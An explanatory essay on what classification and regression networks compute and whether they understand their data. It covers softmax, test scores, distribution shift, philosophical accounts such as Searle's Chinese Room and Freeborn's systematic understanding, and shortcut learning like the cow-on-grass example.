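# Do deep learning models understand the data they process?

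## What do classification and regression networks compute?

Deep learning is a branch of machine learning, in which a computer works out a rule from examples instead of a programmer writing it. Its central tool is the artificial neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable settings. Engineers use these networks to sort photographs, estimate distances from camera images and predict the shapes of proteins. Philosophers, psychologists and engineers have long disagreed about whether a network that does such a job well understands anything about its data. Their dispute is hard to follow without knowing what the networks calculate, which is simpler than people often assume.

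Classification and regression networks differ only at the last step. A classifier assigns an input to one of a set of categories, such as cat, chicken or dog, usually with a score for each category. A regression model outputs one or more numbers, such as the distance to the car ahead.

### Numbers in, numbers out

A network is a function from numbers to numbers. A greyscale photograph enters it as a list of brightness values, one per pixel, so a 50-by-50 picture becomes a list of 2,500 numbers. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI ID a Cat?* treats such a list as the coordinates of a point. Just as two numbers fix a point on a map, 2,500 numbers fix a point in a space of 2,500 dimensions, and every possible 50-by-50 picture has its own point. The cat pictures fill a complicated region of that space, and classifying a new picture means checking which side of a boundary its point falls on.

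The network computes its answer in layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, then adds the results together with another number called the bias. It then applies a fixed rule to the total. The most common rule, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), keeps a positive total and replaces a negative one with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). For example, if a neuron has inputs 3 and 1, weights 2 and −4, and a bias of 1, the total is 6 − 4 + 1 = 3, so the output is 3. If the second input were 2, the total would be −1 and the output would be 0.

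A textbook chapter, *The Construction of Deep Neural Networks*, describes a small network that passes three measurements of a sample to four neurons and outputs a weighted sum of their results. The network has 20 adjustable numbers: 12 weights leading into the neurons, four biases, and four weights leading out. The largest current networks have billions or trillions. The sign of the output gives the label if the task is to tell dogs from cats, and the output itself is the answer if the task is regression.

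The four numbers in the middle are this network's representation of the sample. A representation is the pattern of internal activity that a network computes from an input before it gives an output. A deep network has many layers, so it computes a series of representations, each from the one before.

### Why the function has flat pieces

Without the ReLU or some other nonlinear rule, a hundred layers could compute only what a single layer can, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

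With the ReLU, the graph of the function can bend. If a network has two inputs, its output can be plotted as a height above a plane. Each neuron in the first layer switches between zero and a positive output along a straight line in that plane, and the surface has a fold along that line. Away from the folds, every neuron either outputs zero or passes its total through unchanged, so the network computes an ordinary weighted sum, whose graph is flat. The whole surface therefore consists of flat pieces joined at their edges, like folded paper, except that the outermost pieces extend forever, which matters for inputs far from the data.

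One fold makes two pieces, and a second fold that crosses it makes four. A third fold crosses both earlier ones, which cut it into three segments, and each segment splits an existing piece in two, for a total of seven. A fourth fold brings the total to eleven. Later layers fold a surface that already has folds, and the count then grows much faster. Thirty neurons in a single layer over two inputs can make at most 466 pieces. *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* (Berzal, 2026) presents a bound by which the same thirty neurons, arranged in three layers of ten, make at least 35,000 pieces for some choice of weights.

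In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, the philosopher David Freeborn (2026) writes that neural networks, in a literal sense, "really are sophisticated curve fitters". He trained a network with two internal layers of 24 neurons on 262,144 points sampled around an artificial landscape with a central peak and a crater. The network's output looks like the same landscape made of small flat pieces, which can closely approximate a smooth surface when there are enough of them.

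Mathematicians proved decades ago that a network with even a single internal layer, given enough neurons, can approximate any continuous function over a bounded region as closely as desired. If detecting cats amounts to computing a continuous function, then some setting of such a network's weights will do it well. As Berzal points out, however, the theorems do not guarantee that training will find the right weights, or that a network fitted to a finite set of examples will be right about new ones. Which function a network computes depends on how its makers train it.

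### Training

Training begins with random weights and a training set of examples paired with the right answers, such as ten thousand photographs each labelled "cat", "chicken" or "dog". A loss function calculates a single number, the loss, that measures how far the network's output is from the right answer. An algorithm called gradient descent then calculates how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and adjusts every weight by a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. Training repeats this process many times, typically on a small batch of examples at a time.

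The usual loss for regression is the squared error. If the true distance is 12 metres and the network outputs 10, the loss is 4. If it outputs 6, the loss is 36, so one large error adds more to the loss than several small ones.

Classification needs an extra step, because the last layer produces one score per label and the scores can be any numbers at all, negative ones included. The softmax function converts them into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which makes everything positive, and then divides each result by the sum of them all. Here are scores of 2, 1 and 0 for the three labels that the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) uses as its example:

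| Label | Score | e to the power of the score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| Chicken | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| Dog | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

The middle column adds up to 11.11, so the probability of "cat" is 7.39 divided by 11.11, or 0.67. The network outputs "cat", and its confidence is the probability it assigns to that label.

Softmax is used with the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right label. The loss is about 0.41 if the picture shows a cat and about 2.41 if it shows a dog. The textbook also derives the slope of the loss with respect to each score, which is the probability minus its target, where the target is 1 for the right label and 0 for the others. For the picture of a dog, the slopes are 0.67 for cat, 0.24 for chicken and −0.91 for dog, so the next step of gradient descent adjusts the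 weights to raise the dog score sharply and lower the other two. The loss would reach zero only at a probability of exactly 1, which no finite scores can produce, so even when the network already labels a picture correctly, training can lower the loss by driving the scores further apart.

Both losses compare only the network's outputs with the recorded answers. Two sets of weights that give the same outputs on the training pictures therefore have the same loss, even if those outputs depend on different features of the pictures.

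### No box for "none of these"

The division makes the three probabilities in the table add up to one, so the network cannot output "none of these". Given a picture of a bicycle, it still distributes all of the probability among cat, chicken and dog. This happens even if all three scores are low, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Scores of −98, −99 and −100 produce exactly the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0.

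Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, calls this the closed set assumption. A model trained on cats and dogs relies on the implicit assumption that the world contains no other classes. *Radial Prediction Layer* (2019) locates the same assumption in the softmax formula and notes that it causes trouble when an input is quite unlike all the training examples. An engineer can add a fourth label, "other", but the network then needs training examples of it, and there are endless things that are not cats, chickens or dogs. A plain regression model has a similar problem, since it will return a distance to the car ahead for a picture with no car in it.

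### Where the data come from

High accuracy on the training set "means nothing", according to *Dive into Deep Learning*, because a program could store every picture with its label and look up the answers. A neural network might do the same. In a 2017 experiment that Freeborn describes, Zhang and colleagues trained large networks on randomly assigned labels, and the networks fitted them perfectly. But networks of the same design did well on new pictures when trained on the real labels.

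To find out which has happened, engineers hold out a test set of examples that they don't use in training. Fashion-MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing, has 60,000 pictures for training and 10,000 for testing.

Both parts of Fashion-MNIST come from one source, which produces small grey pictures of single garments in ten equally common categories. The training distribution is that source, together with how often it produces each kind of example. A distribution shift is a difference between the data in training and the data in use. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then deployed at night. Shift is a property of a whole body of data, while a single input is called out-of-distribution, or OOD, if the training distribution would produce it very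 rarely or never. For example, a drawing of a dog is OOD for a network trained only on photographs.

Examples alone don't determine what to expect of new cases, since infinitely many curves pass through any handful of points on a graph. Whatever makes a learner prefer some patterns over others that fit its data equally well is now called its inductive bias. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) traces the idea to a 1980 paper by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who used "bias" for any basis for choosing between generalizations other than consistency with the examples. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, illustrates it with a formula that can include high powers of x but is penalized for each, more heavily for higher powers. If the points lie on a straight line, countless wiggly curves also pass through them, but the penalty makes the line the preferred fit.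 A neural network's inductive bias comes partly from its design. For example, convolutional networks apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image, so they treat a pattern in one corner much as they treat it in another.

### What a test score establishes

Suppose a classifier labels 95% of a fresh test set of 10,000 pictures correctly. The standard error of a measured accuracy is at most √(0.25/n), where n is the number of test examples, which is half a percentage point here. So about 95% of the time, the measured accuracy will be within one point of the classifier's true accuracy on pictures from the same source. Even a sceptic about machine understanding should accept this as a substantial finding, because a lookup table could not have scored 95% on pictures it did not contain. The calculation assumes that nobody chose or tuned the model using the test set, but researchers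 often reuse popular test sets.

But "true accuracy" here means average accuracy on more data from the same source. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a held-out score as a kind of contract about a model's aggregate performance on future data from the training distribution. The score does not guarantee anything beyond that. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a company that wanted a roadside detector for self-driving cars and added images from a game engine to its training data. The detector worked very well on test images from the same engine but failed badly in a real car. The engine had drawn every roadside with the same simple texture, and the network had learned to rely on it.

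D'Amour and colleagues argue that better data alone would not solve this problem. They took working systems for image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and health records, and trained each several times, changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed, which determines things like the starting weights. The resulting models had near-identical held-out scores but performed differently on stress tests, which use specially chosen or altered inputs. Many different functions agree on data from the training source but differ on other inputs, so a test set from that source cannot distinguish between them.

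*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) found that changing the order of the training examples and the starting weights did not affect accuracy on familiar data. Accuracy on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, however, often changed by 10% or more, and in the most extreme case by over 90%.

A high held-out score is good evidence that a network has learned some regularity that holds across its source, but we can't tell from the score which regularity it is. The argument about understanding starts here. A network can label thousands of cat photographs it has never processed before, taken from angles and against backgrounds that no programmer could have listed, and it is hard to see how it could do so without having learned something about cats. Yet a detector with an excellent test score can fail to find the edge of a real road, which any learner driver can see. Freeborn describes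 two natural reactions: how could the models possibly succeed at some tasks unless they understood, and how could they fail at others if they did? Both reactions are reasonable, but they contradict each other. Which one we should reject depends partly on what it would take for a function of this kind to understand something.

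## What would it mean for such a network to understand its input?

Many philosophers start from the idea that understanding something means seeing how its parts fit together. If so, understanding comes in degrees, but beyond that their accounts differ. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) sort these accounts so that people can apply them to machines, without defending any one of them. They argue that anyone who claims a system understands something should specify the system, what it supposedly understands, and the kind of understanding.

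The choice of system and target matters even for an image classifier. The system could be the trained network alone, or the network plus the camera that feeds it and the list that turns its output numbers into words. The target could be cows, photographs of cows, or only the sort of photograph people post online. A sceptic and an enthusiast may agree on everything a network does and still argue about whether it understands, because one is thinking of cows and the other of photographs.

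Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* that the question of understanding remains even if we talk only about performance, as some engineers prefer. Their paper is about language models, but their example applies equally well to a network that reads X-rays. A doctor must decide whether to trust a model's diagnosis of an unusual case. A 95% benchmark score isn't enough, because a model can reach it with shortcuts, features that predict the right answer in the training data but not in general. The model's record on similar cases isn't enough either, because which cases count as similar depends on the disease, which she is still trying to identify. She has to ask whether the output depends on the causes of the illness or on something that merely tends to accompany them. The argument doesn't prove that "understanding" is the best word for this distinction,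 but the doctor can't avoid making it.

### Two systems that predict a fall

Chen and colleagues describe two imaginary systems that take a time in seconds and return how far an object falls in that time. LOOK-UP stores a finite table of measurements. EQUATION calculates d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the items right and EQUATION gets 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance, which affected the measurements in the table. Which system understands falling objects better?

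On an ability-based account, understanding is a matter of what a system can do. If the relevant ability is scoring well on this test, LOOK-UP understands more. But researchers usually treat a test as a sample of some broader ability, and a new question can change which system seems to understand more. With g at 9.8 metres per second squared, EQUATION outputs 30.6 metres for 2.5 seconds, while a table with entries only for whole seconds has no answer. Someone who holds an ability-based account and cares about new cases can therefore prefer the system with the lower score.

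On a model-based account, understanding consists in the internal representation that produces a system's behavior. EQUATION contains the relationship between time and distance, while LOOK-UP contains only pairs of numbers, and this would be true even if both gave identical answers to every test question. On this account, test scores are only indirect evidence of understanding, whereas on an ability-based account, understanding consists in the performance itself. Researchers often call the internal representation a world model if it preserves the structure of what it models and the system uses it to produce its outputs.

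Both accounts have well-known difficulties. If EQUATION accurately predicts how objects fall in a vacuum, does it understand falling objects in general, or only objects falling in a vacuum? Any finite set of successes is consistent with both broader and narrower abilities, so defenders of an ability-based account need some way to decide how broad an ability they have observed. Defenders of a model-based account have to say which internal properties matter, and the techniques for detecting those properties can be unreliable. They also have to address cases where a system has the relevant property but it doesn't help the system perform well. Chen and colleagues imagine a person whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who keeps misapplying it. Most people would hesitate to say that this person understands the law.

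A neural network resembles neither system exactly. Suppose a small ReLU network has learned from whole-second measurements in a vacuum, and one of its straight pieces joins the points for two and three seconds. At 2.5 seconds it outputs 31.9 metres, about 1.2 metres too much. It does better than the table, though no part of it corresponds to the square of the time. With more data and more pieces, the error could shrink until no practical test could detect it. An ability-based account would then rate the network equal to EQUATION over that range of times. On a model-based account, the answer depends on whether many short straight lines can represent a law that none of them expresses.

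### History and experience

Chen and colleagues add two requirements that either account could include. One is that the ability or representation must have come, in the right way, from the thing understood. A company might train a classifier on photographs of wax strawberries that match photographs of real ones pixel for pixel. Training on either set from the same starting weights would produce the same network. Yet we may be inclined to say that the network trained on photographs of real strawberries knows about fruit, while the other knows about wax.

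This requirement complicates the comparison of the two falling-object systems. LOOK-UP's table came from real objects falling through air and so has a direct link to its subject. LOOK-UP might understand something narrow, such as how those objects fell in those conditions, but hardly gravity. The example does not specify EQUATION's history, so people who assume different histories may disagree about whether it understands.

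The other possible requirement is conscious experience. A mother may tell her 13-year-old that she doesn't know what love is, meaning that the girl hasn't felt it. Chen and colleagues find this requirement most plausible for understanding other people, such as someone in grief. It doesn't distinguish LOOK-UP from EQUATION, and there is no widely accepted way to measure experience. They also suggest that experience might be only a means to understanding. Even if a person could form a good internal model of love only by feeling it, the understanding might still consist in the model. The requirement is less appealing for a network that labels cows, but some of the best-known arguments against machine understanding rely on a similar one.

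### The case against

The most famous of these arguments is the Chinese Room. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) imagines that he is locked in a room with Chinese writing, which he can't read, and English rules for matching Chinese symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in more symbols, and he uses the rules to choose which symbols to pass back. Unknown to him, the incoming symbols are questions about a story, and his replies are answers as good as a native speaker's. Searle argues that he still understands no Chinese, and that a computer running the same program doesn't either, because it has nothing that he lacks.

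Searle's argument is easy to adapt to image classifiers. The person in the room gets 2,500 numbers, a book of weights and plenty of paper. The person multiplies, adds, replaces negative totals with zero, and finally writes down the number of the label with the highest score. The person could do this for years without discovering that the numbers are brightness values, let alone that a particular output stands for strawberries. The lecture notes *Deep Learning in Classical and Quantum Physics* (2025) apply Searle's argument to networks that model physical processes and conclude that the networks do not understand those processes.

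Searle had already answered two objections that seem especially relevant to neural networks. One is that a camera would connect the symbols to the world. He replies that the person in the room could receive symbols from a robot's television camera without knowing where they came from, and would just have more symbols to match. The other is that a program could understand Chinese by simulating the firing of neurons in a Chinese speaker's brain. In reply, Searle replaces the rule book with water pipes arranged like the brain's connections, and has the person open and close the valves. He says neither the person nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the simulation copies the pattern of firing but not the brain's power to produce mental states.

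Searle argues that running the right program isn't enough for understanding. He thinks machines can think, since he counts human beings as machines, and he allows that an artefact with the right causal powers could understand. He accepts that understanding comes in degrees, since he understands French less well than English and German less well than French. But he puts the computer's understanding at zero, along with that of his car and his adding machine, because "they are not in that line of business."

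In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block (1981) attacked ability-based accounts more directly. He describes programmers who list all of the finitely many sensible conversations that two people could type in an hour. Their machine finds the conversations that begin with whatever the user has typed so far, picks one at random and prints the next line. Its replies are always sensible, yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He extends the idea to vision. If an eye delivers grids of black and white dots, only finitely many sequences of grids can arrive in a given time, and in principle programmers could list a suitable response to each.

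Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. This conflicts with the view that the right behaviour is sufficient for intelligence, but it isn't an argument against neural networks. Block explicitly allows for intelligent beings that process information very differently from us, and he expects that an intelligent machine would have mechanisms for learning and solving problems. If it did, the intelligence would belong to the machine and not its programmers. A network that learned its weights from examples is, in this respect, unlike a machine that retrieves what somebody wrote down for it. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues against Block that his machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, and that its internal processes are irrelevant.

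Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causation, argues that deep learning is only curve fitting, which can't answer questions about what would happen if someone intervened. Suppose storms occur on 10% of all days but on 80% of days when a barometer reads low. A network trained on the records will learn the 80% figure, which statisticians write as P(storm | low) = 0.8. If someone pushes the needle down by hand, the chance of a storm is still 10%, which Pearl would write as P(storm | do(low)) = 0.1. The records alone can't show that 10% is the right answer, because the same records could have come from a world in which barometers cause storms.

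Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, explains why ordinary training doesn't fill the gap. Under the usual losses, the best possible predictor depends only on the probabilities of the answers given the input. A network close to this optimum will use the effects of what it predicts, or things that merely happen to occur with it, as readily as its causes. This is a strong objection to the claim that a network understands why storms happen. It matters less for a network that only has to name what is in a photograph, although a version of Pearl's question still applies, namely whether the output would still be "cow" if someone replaced the grass with sand.

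The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a related argument about language in 2020. They distinguish form, such as marks on a page, from meaning, which they define as the relation between those marks and what speakers intend to communicate. They argue that a system trained only on form has no way to learn meaning. In their thought experiment, a clever octopus taps an undersea cable between two stranded people and learns to imitate one of them. It does well at small talk, but when the other person is facing a bear and asks how to make a weapon from sticks, it fails because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is.

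An image classifier learns from pictures paired with labels, not just words, so the octopus argument doesn't apply to it directly. But it still has no access to anyone's intention to communicate, and it uses its labels, which are single words or numbers, only to classify images.

### The case for

Someone who thinks that networks do understand can start by pointing out that Block's machine would be too large to build. Its table would need an entry for every possible picture, and the number of possible 50-by-50 pictures in 256 shades of grey has more than 6,000 digits. Even with only black and white dots, the number has 753 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. If a real network labels new photographs correctly, it must be using something far shorter than a list of answers.

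Freeborn makes this idea precise using description length, the number of bits needed to write something down. A hypothesis H captures a pattern in data D if L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D), where L is description length. This means the hypothesis and whatever it leaves unexplained together take fewer bits than the raw data. For example, a table of 1,000 measured falls at 10 bits each takes 10,000 bits. If the formula takes 200 bits and the correction for each measurement takes 3, the total is 3,200. Doubling the number of measurements doubles the length of the table, but the formula still takes 200 bits. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Freeborn calls a pattern real if it allows this kind of compression and supports predictions that are reliably better than chance.

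Freeborn, like Pearl, calls networks curve fitters, but he denies that this rules out understanding. He thinks understanding depends on whether the fitted curve preserves relationships that hold in the thing it models. He also points out that we readily credit people with understanding on similar evidence. A child who correctly sorts unfamiliar pets into cats and dogs plausibly understands something about cats, even if she can't explain how she does it. An athlete who reliably catches a ball understands something about how balls move, whether or not he knows any physics.

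Queloz and Beckmann give a reason to be careful with this comparison. In people, related abilities usually come together, so when someone can do one thing with a subject, we can reasonably expect them to do others. A child who recognises a cat can probably also predict that it will run from a dog, whereas a network that labels cats may have no other ability involving them. The same performance therefore supports a broader conclusion about the child than about the network.

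However, compression, like a high test score, doesn't show which pattern a network has found. The rule "pictures with grass in the lower half are cows" is very short, and it would predict the labels well in a suitable collection of photographs. Freeborn therefore requires that the pattern stay reliable when irrelevant details change.

Searle's person in the room follows every rule but understands no Chinese. The usual answer is that the person is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the paper and the stored symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. No single neuron in a brain understands Chinese either. Searle replies that the person could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese. Searle adds that if the right inputs, outputs and program were enough for understanding,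 we might have to say that a stomach understands, since at some level of description it processes information too.

Searle's reply about memorising is weaker than it looks. A person could work through a chess program's instructions by hand and beat strong players without learning that the game was chess. The skill would belong to the procedure, even though the person carried out every step, so the person's ignorance doesn't show whether the procedure understands. Searle could accept this and still deny that skill is understanding, and the systems reply offers no independent reason to think that it is. The disagreement is over whether understanding requires that the symbols mean something to the system itself. If it does, no amount of skill or internal structure will satisfy Searle. Defenders of the ability-based and model-based accounts can reject the requirement, but the Chinese room alone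 doesn't refute either side.

### Understanding by degrees

Searle wants a yes or a no, but several recent philosophers think that a network can understand part of its subject, or understand it in a limited way. Freeborn proposes four conditions for what he calls systematic understanding. A system understands a property of some target to the extent that:

1. it contains an adequate model of some aspect of the target;
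2. the model tracks the property without memorizing it;
3. stable links, which he calls bridge principles, connect the terms of the model to the target;
4. the system can use the model to derive the property, at least approximately.

For a cow classifier, the model is the network's internal representation, and the property is whether a photograph shows a cow. The bridge principles include the camera, the code that turns the photograph into numbers, and the list that pairs each output with a word. Freeborn counts these as part of the system only if they are fixed in advance and run automatically. Otherwise a user could supply the understanding by interpreting the outputs generously.

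The fourth condition limits what researchers can conclude from a network's internal activity. Suppose an investigator finds that this activity encodes the distance to each cow, but the network doesn't use the information for any output. On Freeborn's account, the finding is evidence that the network carries the information, but it doesn't show that the network can derive the distance, because the investigator does the deriving.

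To test for memorization, Freeborn suggests changing details that shouldn't affect the prediction. Let ω be a situation, such as a cow in a field, and let π be a change that doesn't alter the relevant facts, such as different lighting or another background. Let p̂(S, ω) be the system's prediction. The test requires that p̂(S, ω) ≈ p̂(S, π(ω)) for every situation and every change in some chosen family. A system has greater understanding if its predictions stay stable over a wider family of changes.

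Freeborn offers stability only as a necessary condition. It could hardly be sufficient, since a program that outputs "cow" for every picture would pass. A useful test would also remove the cow and check that the output changes. Choosing the family also requires judging what is irrelevant, which Freeborn accepts will vary with the interests of whoever is asking. For example, the background is irrelevant to whether an animal is a cow, but it could matter to someone who wants to know whether the cow has left its field.

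Freeborn illustrates degrees of understanding with the history of astronomy. Tycho Brahe had excellent tables of where the planets had been, and could predict positions by filling in the gaps. Johannes Kepler derived the positions from ellipses, and Isaac Newton derived the ellipses from a law of force. Freeborn thinks that trained networks often meet his four conditions for some properties, and his small experiments support this view. But he calls their understanding "fractured" because they tend to represent a subject in unnatural terms and use many locally reliable pieces, whereas a scientist would look for a few general principles. Queloz and Beckmann object to "fractured" because it implies that something whole has broken. They argue that many mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to each output of a language model, and that this redundancy can make the output more accurate and robust.

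Boge (2024) gives networks less credit in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, arguing that they have stand-ins for concepts, which he calls functional concept proxies. A proxy is something in a network that plays the same causal role as a concept across a certain set of tasks, but not in some tasks outside that set. For example, a person with the concept of a dog can recognise one, expect it to bark and imagine it wet, while a network may have something that plays the concept's role only in recognition.

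Boge's evidence comes partly from a 2018 study by Bau and colleagues of a network that generates pictures. When they switched off units associated with trees, the trees disappeared from its pictures, so those units helped produce the trees. Other units produced greyish-violet smudges in pictures of bedrooms, and the researchers removed the smudges by switching those units off too. Boge argues that a person who learned about bedrooms would never connect beds with smudges. He infers that the network had learned correlations between patterns of pixels and had no concept of a bed. That inference is open to doubt, since the smudges could come from a fault in how the network draws rather than in what it has learned about beds.

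Boge also says that an automatic door with an electric eye presumably has a functional concept proxy for a person, because its designers put one there. In his view, deep networks are different because they develop proxies themselves. But if a door can have a proxy, having one is little evidence of understanding. Researchers can learn much more about understanding by measuring the range of tasks in which the proxy works.

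Boge worries that networks may come to predict things from features for which people have no concept, so that people can predict more than they understand. Whether people gain understanding by using a network is a separate question from whether the network understands anything. The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that people can learn about a phenomenon from an opaque model if other evidence connects the model to the phenomenon. Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart reply that a poor grasp of the model limits what people can learn from it.

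### What does a label mean to a classifier?

All these accounts assume that a network's states and outputs can be about something. Chen and colleagues take the example of a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, that assigns a picture to "class 949". People know from the accompanying list that class 949 is strawberries, but the network has only the number. If someone swapped the strawberry and bus numbers throughout the training data, the network would learn just as well, because nothing about the number 949 connects it to strawberries.

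The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised the general difficulty in 1990 and named it the symbol grounding problem. Someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone would fail, because each entry would lead only to more symbols they couldn't read. Harnad concluded that some symbols must connect to the world through the ability to pick out the things they stand for. He suggested neural networks as a natural candidate for learning the features that make this possible. Other symbols could then build on the grounded ones, so someone who could recognise horses and stripes might learn what a zebra is from a description.

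A strawberry classifier partly meets this standard, because it can pick out strawberries from the light they reflect. Whether that is enough depends on how much contact with the world grounding requires. The network has never handled or tasted a strawberry, and it can't combine the symbol 949 with other symbols, as a person combines "horse" and "stripes". Many critics of language models, including Harnad, hold that meaning requires a connection to the world through both sensing and acting. A network that only receives photographs has, at most, the sensing connection.

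Causal history can also connect the number to the fruit. Class 949 is about strawberries because the photographs showed strawberries and the people who labelled them were referring to strawberries. This is a reason to be cautious about artificial training data. Pictures from a game engine can improve a network's scores, but they weaken its link to real roads and fruit.

It is harder to say what a network represents when it makes mistakes. Suppose that a detector inside a network becomes active when a picture shows a cow, and also when it shows an empty pasture. In the second case, the detector could be misrepresenting the pasture as a cow or correctly representing something else. In 1981 the philosopher Fred Dretske proposed that what a state represents depends on the information it carries about the world. On the simplest version of that idea, the detector seems to represent cow-or-pasture,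 because its activity reliably indicates that one or the other is present, and so it is correct both times. The same reasoning would turn every mistake into a correct report of something more complicated. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because "cow or pasture" is a disjunction, a statement of alternatives joined by "or".

Dretske answered by looking at the period of learning. If the detector responded only to cows while the learner was acquiring it, it represents cows, and a later response to an empty pasture is an error. This answer seems to suit networks well, because their training usually has a definite end. But the detector would also have responded to an empty pasture during training, if one had come up. And if every cow in the training pictures stood on grass, the detector indicated grass as reliably as cows.

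Ruth Millikan, another philosopher, instead explains representation by function. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping helped hearts to survive and spread. On her view, what a state represents similarly depends on what it was selected to do. Training is a kind of selection, since it keeps changes to the weights that reduce the loss. If the training data include pictures of empty pasture labelled "no cow", a detector's response to grass increases the loss on those pictures, which is a reason to call the response a malfunction. If cows and pasture always appear together, a response to either reduces the loss equally, so nothing in the training favours describing the detector's function as detecting cows rather than pasture.

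The puzzle becomes easier if we separate the detector from the word in the output list. The people who labelled the pictures used "cow" for an animal, and the system's users read it that way, so the output "cow" is false for a picture of an empty pasture. The detector may still be responding accurately to grass. A system's outputs about cows can therefore be false even if nothing in the system represents cows.

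### What would count as evidence

Chen and colleagues imagine four scientists who disagree about whether a certain AI system understands anxiety. One has found internal activity that corresponds to features of anxiety, another has excellent test results, a third has studied the system's training, and the fourth has a theory of what the system experiences. They can accept all of each other's findings and still disagree, unless they say which account of understanding they are using. For a network that labels cows, the relevant findings would be roughly these:

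| Account or requirement | Evidence for understanding | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Ability-based | Correct labels for cows in new places, poses and lighting | Failure when the cow stands on sand |
| Model-based | Internal activity that corresponds to cows and affects the output | Activity that corresponds to grass, or that has no effect on the output |
| Causal history | Training pictures of real cows, labelled by people who were looking at the animals | Pictures or labels with little connection to real cows |
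| Conscious experience | A well-supported theory on which the network has experiences | A well-supported theory on which it has none |

Freiesleben gives two testable conditions for the model-based account. Part of a network represents a concept if it becomes active for instances of the concept, and if removing or altering that part changes how the concept affects the network's predictions. A correlation alone satisfies only the first condition. A detector that is active for every cow could be responding to grass, or it could be responding to cows but have no influence on the label.

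Tests of ability depend on the model-based account more than they seem to. A researcher who considers a cow on sand a fair test has already decided that the animal matters and the ground does not, which is a claim about the structure a good model of cows should have. Chen and colleagues leave open whether the two accounts therefore converge in practice. In at least some experiments, both require the same procedure, in which the researcher changes the grass but not the cow and records any change in the label and in the activity inside the network.

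## Which features do classifiers rely on?

In the best-known story about a network that relied on the wrong feature, an army trains a network on photographs of woodland, half of them with tanks among the trees. The network correctly sorts all of these photographs and others held back from training, but does no better than chance on a new set taken later. In the first set, all the tank pictures came from a cloudy day and all the empty ones from a sunny day, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

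This probably never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions of the story going back to 1992, and they contradict each other on almost every detail, including whose tanks they were, which pictures were sunny, and whether the network relied on brightness, shadows or a mistake in developing the film. None leads back to an original report. The story may have grown out of a suggestion by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. He recalled hearing a talk in the early 1960s about a network that detected tanks, and suggesting from the audience that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. There is no sign that anyone tested this. Engineers at Philco-Ford were working on tank recognition at about that time, and their early studies describe a step that removes differences in overall brightness. But the Army classified their final reports, so they could not publish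 the results.

Another computer scientist, Thomas Dietterich, admits to making the same mistake in actual research. His team photographed insects of 54 classes in vials of alcohol, one class at a time. The alcohol contained bubbles that differed from day to day. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a map of the pixels that influenced it showed that it was using the bubbles and not the insects.

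### How a network comes to prefer the grass

A classifier might be trained on 1,000 pictures, 500 of cows and 500 of camels, in which 95% of the cows stand on grass and 95% of the camels stand on sand. The animal's shape always predicts the label correctly, and the ground does so 95% of the time. If the classifier used only the ground, it would score 95% on these pictures and about 95% on a test set from the same source.

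If the classifier is then used where half the cows and half the camels stand on grass, the ground no longer helps to tell them apart, and accuracy falls to 50%, the same as random guessing. If half the cows are on grass but 95% of the camels are still on sand, accuracy is the average of 50% and 95%, or 72.5%.

Shape is a better feature than the ground even in training, but a network may still rely on the ground because it is easier to learn. A single neuron can add up the greenness of the lower half of a picture, whereas recognising a cow from any angle takes many neurons in several layers. The network therefore learns the ground first, which weakens the training signal for learning anything else.

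For each picture, the slope of the cross-entropy loss is the predicted probability minus its target, and its size measures how strongly the picture pushes the network towards any feature that identifies the animal, such as shape. At the start, the network gives each label a probability of 0.5, so each of the 1,000 pictures pushes with a strength of 0.5, for a total of 500. Once the network has made the best possible use of the ground, it gives a probability of 0.95 to the label that usually goes with that ground. Each of the 950 typical pictures then pushes with a strength of 0.05, and each of the 50 exceptions with 0.95, for a total of 95. The push towards learning shape has dropped by about four fifths, and the average loss has already fallen from 0.69 to 0.20.

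About three quarters of the remaining loss comes from the 50 exceptions. The network can remove that loss equally well by learning shape or by memorising the 50 pictures. Without exceptions, the network could bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero using the ground alone, and the training pressure to learn shape would fade away.

Researchers call this preference for easy features simplicity bias. This inductive bias is often useful because simple patterns are frequently the right ones, but it leads to shortcuts when the simple pattern holds only in the training data.

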